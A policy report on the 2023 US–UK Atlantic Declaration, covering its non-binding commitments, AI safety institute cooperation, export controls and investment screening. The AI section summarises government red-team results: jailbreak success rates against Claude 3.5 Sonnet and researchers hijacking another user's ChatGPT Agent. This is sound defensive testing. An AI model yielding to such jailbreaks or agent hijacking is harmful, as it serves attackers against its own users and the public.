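# The 2023 US–UK Atlantic Declaration on critical technologies and AI cooperation

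## What the two governments agreed in June 2023

The Atlantic Declaration is a joint US–UK statement on economic and technological cooperation. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it at the White House on 8 June 2023, with an action plan covering artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, export rules, personal data, clean energy and defence. The two governments presented it as the latest in a series that began with the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill stated their aims for the post-war world. Biden and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had set out a New Atlantic Charter in the White House's *Joint Statement on the Visit to the United Kingdom* (2021).

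Sunak had inherited a promise to seek a free trade agreement with the United States, a treaty that would remove tariffs and other barriers on most of the trade between the two countries. His Conservative Party won the 2019 election on a manifesto, quoted in Vote for Policies' *Ensure 80 per cent of UK trade is covered*, that aimed to cover 80% of British trade with such agreements within three years, "starting with the USA, Australia, New Zealand and Japan". Many people hoped that an American agreement would partly make up for the access to the European Union's market that Britain lost through Brexit, as DW's *UK-US* (2023) explained. British and American negotiators held five rounds of talks in 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency. They disagreed on issues including food safety, online commerce, financial services and drug prices, and the talks ended without an agreement. According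 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026), neither Biden nor the second Trump administration revived them.

By 2023 both governments were more worried about security. The White House's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) lists "authoritarian states such as Russia and the People's Republic of China" first among the new challenges to international stability, ahead of disruptive technologies and climate change. In Biden's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), Sunak more bluntly accused countries like China and Russia of being willing to "steal our intellectual property" and to withhold crucial resources such as energy.

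### The five pillars

The action plan has five parts, which the governments call pillars:

1. **Critical and emerging technologies.** The governments list five: semiconductors, quantum technologies, AI, advanced telecommunications and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things for industrial or medical use). They plan joint research, more private investment and easier movement of skilled people.
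2. **Technology protection, economic security and supply chains.** This pillar covers export controls, investment in sensitive technologies abroad, and sanctions on Russia.
3. **Digital transformation.** Here the governments deal with transfers of personal data, cooperation on AI, and techniques for analysing data without exposing the people it describes.
4. **Clean energy.**
5. **Defence, health security and space.**

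The last two pillars fall mostly outside technology policy. They include a one-year plan for clean energy supply chains, a civil nuclear partnership meant to reduce reliance on Russian fuel, joint work on biological threats and drug-resistant infections, and closer cooperation on commercial space flight.

The governments said that senior White House and Downing Street officials would meet twice a year to keep the work moving. Both the plan and the meetings are called ADAPT, for Atlantic Declaration Action Plan.

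### A political statement without legal force

Sunak called the declaration an "agreement" several times on the day it was announced. A month later, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), he referred to his Washington visit, "where we signed the Atlantic Declaration". Official sources describe it more modestly. In the published text, which has no signature block, the two governments are "announcing" the declaration, and Biden told reporters that he was "releasing a new plan". The American archive files it under joint statements, and the page for the UK government's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) classes it as a policy paper.

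Under the US State Department's current criteria, in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a document's legal status depends mainly on whether the parties intend to be legally bound, so its title does not settle the question. Officials look for evidence of that intent in precise wording, with objective criteria for judging performance, and to a lesser degree in formal features such as signatures and an entry-into-force date. The department published these criteria four months after the White House announcement, but the US government's drafting advice is older. Its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, archived in 2008, advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" when they do not want legal obligations, and suggests "intend to" instead.

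The declaration closely fits that advice. It never uses "shall", uses "agreement" only for other documents, and repeatedly uses "intend to". It has no clause on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal. However, it often uses "will", which the American guidance discourages as ambiguous. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, told other treaty lawyers that British practice ordinarily uses "will" as the non-binding substitute for "shall". The drafters also left out an express disclaimer, although Britain had put one in its joint statements with Finland and Sweden a year earlier, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*. The rest of the evidence outweighs these two points. The declaration was a political commitment, and neither government could take the other to a tribunal for breaking it.

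The declaration was quick to produce because it was not binding. An American president can enter into such an instrument without a vote in Congress, although Congress may have to pass laws before the government can carry it out, as the US government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice* explains. In Britain, the 2010 law that requires ministers to lay treaties before Parliament does not cover non-binding arrangements. Later governments were also free to choose which parts of the declaration to pursue. By March 2025 both leaders had left office, and a minister in the new Labour government said it was taking a "case-by-case approach" to the declaration's initiatives, according to Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2025).

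The declaration set no budget. It comes closest to a funding commitment where the United States "welcomes funding from the United Kingdom" for more Marshall and Fulbright scholarships in science and engineering. The £14 billion of American investment in Britain that Sunak cited at the press conference came from a separate announcement earlier that week. The only means of enforcement was the twice-yearly meetings, where officials could press one another about slow progress.

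### How firm the promises were

The *Atlantic Declaration Progress Review*, by the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, later counted sixteen commitments. Their wording shows that they differ considerably in strength.

| Strength | Words in the text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "within the next twelve months" | Setting up an investor council; updating a shared workplan on critical and emerging technologies |
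| Dated | "by the end of 2023" | Choosing near-term actions on clean energy supply chains |
| Accepted in principle, no date | "committed in principle" | The Data Bridge, which would let personal data flow from the UK to certified US companies |
| Intention | "intend to immediately begin negotiations" | An agreement on critical minerals |
| Intention | "intend to launch" | Joint work on privacy-enhancing technologies |
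| Exploration | "exploring collaborative R&D" | Advanced semiconductors |
| Exploration | "committed to studying opportunities" | Nuclear power and propulsion in space |

Outsiders can check whether the governments kept the dated promises, but most of these are promises to set up bodies and write plans. Creating the investor council would fulfil that promise even if technology companies received no extra money. The governments also promised to start exploring semiconductor research "in the next twelve months", and a few meetings would be enough to meet that commitment.

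The declaration uses "commit" for both firm and weak promises. The United States "commits to attend at a high level" the AI safety summit that Sunak was planning for later that year, but in the space section the two governments are "committed" only to studying an issue. On defence, Biden only "plans to ask" Congress to treat Britain as a domestic source under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets Washington invest in strategic industries, and Congress could refuse.

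The wording on AI research is among the loosest in the declaration. The entry under the first pillar is one line about "accelerating our cooperation on AI", with a focus on safe and responsible development. It has no date, named project or baseline for measuring acceleration.

### Reactions in June 2023

Much of the British coverage began with the missing trade agreement. At the press conference, Chris Mason, the BBC's political editor, asked Sunak whether the announcement was an admission of failure. Mason later argued in the BBC's *What Sunak's Atlantic Declaration is* (2023) that Sunak owed his mandate to the 2019 manifesto, so reporters should point out the gap between what it offered and what he was now promoting. He also conceded that a full agreement had been unlikely throughout Biden's presidency, and that negotiating one would take longer than either leader had before his next election.

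David Lammy, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, also complained that the government had not won "ally status" under the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises clean technology and offers tax credits for electric cars (HuffPost UK, *Sunak Hails 'Atlantic Declaration' Despite Abandoning UK-US Free Trade Deal*, 2023).

Peter Walker wrote in the Guardian article *PM signs pact with Biden as hope of trade deal vanishes* that the declaration was in some ways "little more than a series of economic minideals", with few details and no estimate of the overall benefit. The text supports him in that it created few new mechanisms. The research initiatives were to run through existing forums, including a US–UK science agreement and a regular dialogue on technology and data, and much of what the governments added was aspirational. Walker still thought the symbolism mattered. British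 officials had linked the declaration to the "new Washington consensus", the case for a more interventionist economic policy that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had made that spring. Some of Sunak's ministers had condemned such policies as protectionist.

John Springford of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, expected the declaration to raise economic growth slightly. In the CER's *Sunak announces 'Atlantic Declaration' to boost UK-US ties after Biden talks* (2023), he said that some technology and defence companies would find parts of it useful, but that the average person would not notice a rise in income. He also said it would not make up for the damage Brexit had done to trade with the EU. He gave no figure, and the effect would have been hard to estimate with so few of the measures settled.

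The harshest criticism came from Ted Bromund (2023), who wrote in *In U.K. Relations, Biden Administration Substitutes "Declarations" for Action* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He argued that Biden had no trade policy and was offering allies talks instead of access to the American market. In his view, the minerals negotiations would only repair harm that the Inflation Reduction Act had just done to British producers, and any remaining substance rested on the belief that "governments know best", with business left to follow official rules.

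Bromund was right about market access, since the declaration does not lower any tariffs. But he overstated the exclusion of business. The governments planned to bring in leading investors and consult companies on supply chains, though officials would set the terms. Leslie Vinjamuri of Chatham House, a London think tank, saw the same reliance on executive power but approved of it, telling VOA that Britain was being pragmatic in choosing gains that did not have to go through Congress. This was true of most of the plan, though the part involving the Defense Production Act did need Congress to act.

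Sunak told Mason that the two countries should ask what would help their citizens most, and soonest. With Biden beside him, he argued that the new dangers were largely economic, and that "specific, targeted measures" on supply chains and technology would bring benefits faster than a broad treaty. According to the UK government's *UK and US launch first-of-its kind economic partnership*, one of these measures, the Data Bridge, would make data transfers easier for about 55,000 British businesses and save them an estimated £92.4 million a year.

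### Whether a trade agreement is a fair standard

It is fair to judge the government against the promise of a US trade agreement, because the Conservatives made that promise and ministers cited the declaration when asked about it. When a member of the House of Lords asked when an American agreement was likely, the department replied that the United States was not negotiating traditional free trade agreements with anyone, and then described the declaration (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*).

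On 29 June, Kemi Badenoch, the trade secretary, said that the Trump administration had been willing to negotiate a free trade agreement, that Biden's was not, and that this had "nothing to do with the UK" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). Her claim about Biden's administration is well supported. Her claim about the UK is too generous, because the 2020 talks with a willing administration also failed, and Britain had set its own limits on them. In the UK government's *UK-US Free Trade Agreement*, ministers had ruled out any discussion of the prices that the National Health Service pays for drugs.

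The comparison is less useful as a test of the document. A full trade agreement would have been worth more, but most households would not have noticed the difference. In 2020 British officials estimated that an agreement would eventually add £15.3 billion to trade between the two countries and £1.8 billion to British wages. According to evidence given to a UK Parliament committee, the official estimate of the gain was between 0.07% and 0.16% of national income after ten years. Springford's remark about the average person would also apply to much of that gain.

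The declaration and a trade agreement also cover different subjects. British exporters were paying £451 million a year in American tariffs, which a trade agreement could have cut but the declaration did not change. But the detailed objectives Britain published for the 2020 trade talks contain nothing on aligning export controls, restricting investment in Chinese technology or testing AI models for danger. Sunak's argument about fit is sound on those subjects, because a trade agreement was never going to cover them.

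The declaration looks weak where it overlaps with what Britain sought in 2020. Britain wanted access to American public procurement under "clear and enforceable rules", but in 2023 it got only Biden's plan to make a request to Congress about defence investment.

Sunak's claim about speed was a forecast that nobody could judge in June 2023. The most useful standard for judging the declaration that day came from Duncan Edwards, who ran BritishAmerican Business, the trade association that later counted the commitments. He welcomed the declaration but warned that it "signals intent rather than actual agreement" (BritishAmerican Business, 2023). He said its value to companies would depend on real outcomes in critical minerals, the Data Bridge, defence procurement, and joint work on technologies such as AI and quantum.

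## Cooperation on AI safety and data

The declaration addresses AI mainly in a single paragraph of its third pillar, on digital transformation. The two governments accept that they should act to unlock AI's benefits and reduce its risks. They repeat the first pillar's pledge to accelerate cooperation, welcome work under way in forums such as the OECD, the United Nations and the G7, and recognise "the need to go further".

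The only dated promise was that the United States would send senior representatives to Sunak's AI safety summit. According to the White House text, the summit's purposes included exploring ways to evaluate and monitor AI risks. The declaration's paragraph on AI safety does not mention national testing institutes, joint tests or British access to American models, which became the main part of the cooperation over the next three years.

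### Bletchley Park and the two institutes

Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo represented the United States, which had promised to attend.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. That agreement led to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the research, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the full report in early 2025. At the summit, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies also agreed voluntarily to work together on testing new models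 before release. Britain has needed the companies' consent to access American models ever since.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, launched a testing body called the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the summit. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), she called it the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI for the public interest. The same week, the United States announced its own testing body, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both governments said from the start that the institutes would work together.

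### The April 2024 memorandum

Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. The summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists what the institutes intended to do:

1. Develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and procedures.
2. Carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model.
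3. Work together on technical research into AI safety.
4. Explore exchanges of staff.
5. Share information across all their activities, as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow.

They also planned to work with other governments on international standards for testing AI.

The joint test was the only item with a clear measure of success, but it was a modest step because anyone can test a publicly accessible model. The summary did not entitle either institute to see a model before its release. The reference to contracts also matters because the institutes made their own agreements with AI companies, and a company's terms could prevent one institute from sharing what it had learned with the other.

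The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presents the memorandum as following through on commitments made at Bletchley Park. Donelan described it to Parliament in the same way. The memorandum is therefore linked to the Atlantic Declaration through the Bletchley summit, which Sunak was already planning when he and Biden announced the declaration.

### The joint tests of 2024

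The institutes soon did more than the memorandum required. In late 2024 they tested two American models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Their developers have long since replaced both models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the joint testing, each institute ran its own tests, and the two then worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave their initial results to the developer before release. Some tests were sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps with software tools inside a virtual computer. Experts also watched the models at work to see where they got stuck.

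The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and from the institutes' two technical reports. Each "best rival" is the highest-scoring older model that the institute tested alongside the new one.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
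| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking scores, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The machine learning score runs from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best improvement humans had achieved).

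Only the US institute published results on biology. It used multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in laboratory procedures. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of them, but with software tools it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best older models on the same kinds of questions, and it also improved with tools.

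The most worrying findings concerned Sonnet's safeguards. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards. Both institutes looked for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. An attack that British testers had developed against the previous version of Sonnet worked unchanged on 78% of harmful requests in one public collection at the first attempt, and on 98% within five attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Another attack, on Sonnet working as an agent, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. The institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

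The institutes warned readers not to treat these results as a judgement on whether a model was safe or fit for release. They had limited time and tested only a few kinds of ability. Users with more time would probably find better ways to get results from the models and defeat the safeguards. The version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which may explain some of its lower scores.

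Small differences in the table mean little. The UK institute had only 13 or 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks, so one more success raised a model's score by seven or eight percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on these tasks in the first report and 46% in the second. The o1 technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives o1's score as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results, and NIST used the lower figure.

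Even so, the two governments did more in the exercise than they had promised in the memorandum. They examined unreleased commercial models, published most of their methods and told the companies about weaknesses before the public could use the models.

### New names and closer work on security

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two continued to cooperate after the change of American administration, and much of the work published that year was about finding and fixing security weaknesses.

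Anthropic gave both institutes early access to its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers found a range of vulnerabilities and that it used the findings to strengthen the system.

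The two institutes worked on different problems at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, in July 2025. The company's engineers first thought that the flaws CAISI found were impossible to exploit. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in about half of attempts, CyberScoop reported. British testers worked with OpenAI from May to August on ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse.

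NIST (2025) described this work as a partnership with the UK institute but referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for details. The 2024 reports had set out methods, scores and error margins at length. In 2025, outsiders learned about the results largely from the companies whose products the institutes had tested, which makes the work harder to judge.

The institutes have also developed methods together, including attacks that CAISI used in its own tests of agent hijacking, according to NIST. Both institutes helped to analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents running on 13 different models, NIST reported. They have also tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than leading American models, according to UK AISI.

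### The 2026 dispute over access

In 2026 the US government began to control who could use the newest American AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Later in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

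In September 2026, Anthropic did not let British testers examine its Mythos 5.1 model before release. It was the first time the company had left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern among officials in London, as cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations rather than excluding only the British, and it said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

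On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model. The first, Mythos 5.1, came before the news of the request, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was following the same request or an earlier restriction.

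The administration's stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This has some logic, since a model that finds software flaws well can help attackers as well as defenders, and an early review gives defenders a head start. But a senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was fairly new, because British and American testers had both examined Sonnet and o1 before release in 2024, and Anthropic had given both institutes early access to its safeguards in 2025.

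On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the UK institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), interpreted this as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. It noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, described the reversal as a big win for Britain and said the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

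The interruption lasted at least a month, since British testers had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between two newspaper reports.

### Whether the institute needs a firmer footing

The White House could easily interrupt the arrangement because the developers are American and give Britain access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it one would take legislation. They argue that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, even though it has used that access well and found dozens of vulnerabilities.

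The case against a major change is that the system recovered quickly. The White House backed down within weeks, and Britain regained its access without a new law. The UK institute is also useful to the Americans, whose testers used its Inspect software to build their agents for the o1 hacking tests. This gives Britain goodwill but little leverage, because Inspect is open source and the Americans could keep using it after a quarrel.

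The quick recovery is only partly reassuring. The administration again allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to, and it could withdraw that permission again. The dispute also came a year after the two governments signed the non-binding Technology Prosperity Deal, whose general promise of cooperation had not protected British access.

A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would solve only part of the problem. It would help if a company lost interest in cooperating, but it would not free an American company from a US export order, and a developer facing conflicting demands might keep its model out of Britain. A firm American commitment to give British testers access would address the problem more directly, but neither the declaration nor the published summary of the memorandum contains one.

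Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, and to research subjects such as how to trace what AI agents do. The institute could do much of this whatever the White House decided. But this work would not replace pre-deployment testing, which lets a government find a dangerous ability while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards.

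### The two data promises

The Data Bridge was one of the declaration's quickest results. It took effect on 12 October 2023, four months after the announcement, but the two governments were already finalising their assessments when they published the declaration.

British law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections the government has not approved. A British business sending customer records to the United States usually had to add special terms to its contract and assess the risks of the transfer. Under the Data Bridge, it can skip those steps if the American recipient has joined. To join, a company certifies to the US Commerce Department that it follows the privacy rules of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a similar arrangement for European data, and then opts in to a UK extension. Only companies that the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation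 regulates can take part, which excludes most banks and insurers.

This design made the data bridge quick to set up, but it ties Britain to a framework it does not control. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's courts to annul the European side of the framework. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and he appealed. Annulment would not automatically repeal the British rules, but American companies would have less reason to maintain the certification the bridge depends on.

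The other promise was to launch a collaboration on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the individuals it describes. With federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a shared AI model while each keeps its patient records on its own computers. The governments hoped such methods would help them learn more from data and train AI models responsibly. They had already run joint prize competitions in the field and announced the winners in March 2023. But by June 2024, a year after the declaration, business reviewers had found no progress on the new collaboration.

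## Technology controls, investment and supply chains

Under the declaration's second pillar, the two governments aimed to keep sensitive technology from countries that might use it against them. They wrote that many of their existing tools "were designed for a different time" and planned to align their export and investment rules more closely. Elsewhere in the plan, they promised to steer private money into their own technology companies, secure mineral supplies and make defence trade easier.

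### Export controls

One country's export controls work less well when an ally that makes similar products has looser rules. For example, the United States might stop an American company from selling a chipmaking machine to a factory in China. If a British company can sell a comparable machine without a licence, the American company loses the sale and the factory still makes its chips. A buyer can also route goods through the country with the looser rules. Knowledge is the easiest to transfer, because an engineer can email a design file abroad in seconds. The governments called this problem "intangible transfers".

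Governments have usually tried to close gaps between their export controls by agreeing on common lists in groups like the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers weapons and dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses). Its members, which include Russia, decide by consensus, so one objection can keep a new technology off the list. In the declaration, the US and UK acknowledged that the multilateral system was struggling and promised to consult each other on alternatives.

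Britain made the more specific promises. It said it would finish assessing the effects of its recently widened Military End Use Controls, which can apply to unlisted goods bound for certain foreign armed forces, by autumn 2023. It also promised to consult the public later that year on updating its export rules and on targeting particular uses and buyers. The consultation did not open in 2023. In April 2024 ministers said it would begin "shortly" and that they would give details of the review of the military controls later, according to UK Parliament's *Economic Security* (2024). The consultation was then on hold until after the general election, according to *An Opportunity Not to be Missed* (Lentini, Adam and Edwards, 2024), a report for BritishAmerican Business.

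Britain tightened its export controls without waiting for the consultation. From 1 April 2024, exporters needed a licence to send certain semiconductor, quantum, cryogenic (very low-temperature) and 3D-printing technology, and some advanced materials, to any destination, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2024/04* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *UK Expands Export Controls to Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies* describes controls on graphics processors and other chips suited to AI, and on some chipmaking tools. The legal text, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, also covers "transfer by electronic means", so emailing a controlled design abroad requires a licence.

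The government then widened a general licence, which spares exporters a separate application for each sale. The licence let them send the newly controlled items to EU countries, the United States, Japan, Australia and some other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Issues General Licence for Exports of Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. The new controls therefore mainly affected sales to countries the licence did not cover, including China.

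Lentini and colleagues wrote that these changes brought Britain into alignment with American controls on technology for AI chips. The two countries do control the same technology, but it is less certain that they allow the same exports, because each government still decides for itself whether to permit the sale of a listed item. London and Washington could reach opposite decisions about selling the same machine to the same Chinese buyer.

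The declaration's influence on the new controls is also unclear. The official notice does not mention the declaration, and says that Britain and "a number of like-minded countries" had committed to introduce the controls. Baker McKenzie's *UK Export Control Joint Unit announces export control amendments* (2024) described them as part of a wider trend towards national controls on advanced technology, which also included the United States and some EU members.

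British exporters gained some benefit because Britain's export controls matched American ones. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced its own controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking tools and related items. It waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, including Britain.

Britain has kept expanding its list of controlled technologies. In November 2025 it moved the emerging technologies into its main dual-use regulation and added more chipmaking equipment, according to Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025). That year's second set of regulations took effect on 16 December, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026)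 announced further changes covering chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The government again attributed the technology controls to its "wider international commitments".

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls since the declaration. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on chipmaking tools in December 2024. In January 2026 it began reviewing case by case some sales of advanced chips to China that it would previously have refused by default, and in June it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. A British government that wants to match American rules has to decide whether to follow each change.

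*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. On that view, matching export controls across allies gives them more time, but the result depends on how they use it.

### Outbound investment

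Export controls do not stop an investor from financing a Chinese company that is developing its own version of a controlled technology. Investors often bring contacts, management experience and technical advice as well as money. In the declaration, the two governments said they wanted to prevent their companies' "capital and expertise" from helping countries of concern improve their armed forces and intelligence services.

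The United States was already preparing investment controls, and Biden signed an executive order on them in August 2023. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI, and applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury's detailed rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban some investments and require investors to report others.

Biden issued the order under emergency economic powers, so a later president could have revoked it. In May 2024 testimony, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepted that these powers were sufficient but argued that legislation would be more durable (CNAS, 2024). In December 2025, Congress put the controls into law as part of its annual defence bill and extended them to more countries and technologies.

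Britain had promised only to develop an "evidence base" by "swiftly engaging" businesses and financiers. Two weeks after the announcement, in *Addressing the national security risks posed by certain types of outbound investment* (2023), the UK government put the trade department in charge and said that a new forum would let companies discuss economic security with officials.

In April 2024, ten months after the declaration, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that a "very small proportion" of outbound investments could raise security concerns, as Clifford Chance's *UK government is considering national security screening of outbound investments* (2024) reported. His department told Parliament that the available data were "extremely limited" and evidence of the risk was therefore "scarce". The government, which had promised swift engagement, planned another twelve months of discussions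 with allies and businesses. The trade department would set up a review team to study the risk and consider whether ministers needed new powers, according to the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister to boost economic defences against threats*.

Dowden's department also said that ministers could already use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, Britain's law for screening investments for security risks, to intervene in certain outbound deals, and it promised guidance on how. The Labour government kept relying on that Act and other existing laws. It rejected MPs' call for an economic security bill, according to Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026). As of February 2026, then, Britain had no counterpart to the American lists of banned and reportable investments.

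The declaration left each government to act on its own timeline, so Britain did not break its word by moving more slowly. The scarcity of evidence was a fair reason to avoid costly new rules, but it also meant that ministers could not show the risk was small. If American investors had to withdraw from a Chinese chip company and a London fund could take their place, the American rules would be less effective, just as export controls are when countries' rules don't match.

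### Britain's trade with China

Following Washington could be expensive for Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) puts British trade with China at £140 billion a year, about 7% of the country's total trade. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found that businesses had welcomed the government's recent re-engagement with Beijing. It warned that if ministers did not form their own strategy, others "in Washington or Beijing" would set the terms on which Britain deals with China.

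The governments argue that openness also has drawbacks. Dowden accepted that overseas investment strengthened the British economy, but he cited Russia driving up gas prices and Chinese economic coercion as examples of countries exploiting trade links. A chip or investment that improves a rival's weapons could also do harm that trade figures do not measure.

The committee wants ministers to define a small "red zone" of capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies, and to close that zone to Chinese trade and investment. It also wants ministers to help British companies in less sensitive sectors sell more to China.

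The same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, had already criticised the government for doing too little in a February 2026 report on economic security, which warned that Britain could become "the weak link in Western economic security defences". According to Beyond the Vote, ministers had fully accepted only four of its 25 recommendations and declined to publish a list of the capabilities they considered essential. The government replied that its approach was consistent across sectors and balanced competing priorities.

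Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and moved investment screening into the enlarged business department, according to BCLP's *UK Investment Screening*. In September, RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* said it was still unclear which capabilities the new government would decide that Britain must control.

The controls adopted so far cover a narrow range of advanced goods, so they probably threaten only a small part of the £140 billion directly. The greater danger for Britain is that China retaliates or that Washington asks for much broader restrictions. Ministers could refuse such a request more easily if they could point to a published list of essential capabilities.

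### Private capital and joint research

The governments also wanted to build up their own technology industries. New companies in fields such as quantum computing often need large sums years before they have much to sell. To help fund such companies, the declaration provided for a US–UK Strategic Technologies Investor Council, in which leading investors and national security experts would look for funding gaps and "unlock new private investment".

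The council met for the first time on 21 May 2024, just inside the twelve-month deadline. The White House hosted the meeting on the same day as one between senior officials led by Jake Sullivan and his British counterpart, Tim Barrow. According to the White House's short public account, investors discussed ways to raise private capital and close funding gaps. The account does not name the investors or announce any investment. Weeks later, BritishAmerican Business was still waiting to learn who the council's members were, how often they would meet and whether they would publish their discussions. It is unclear whether the council met again.

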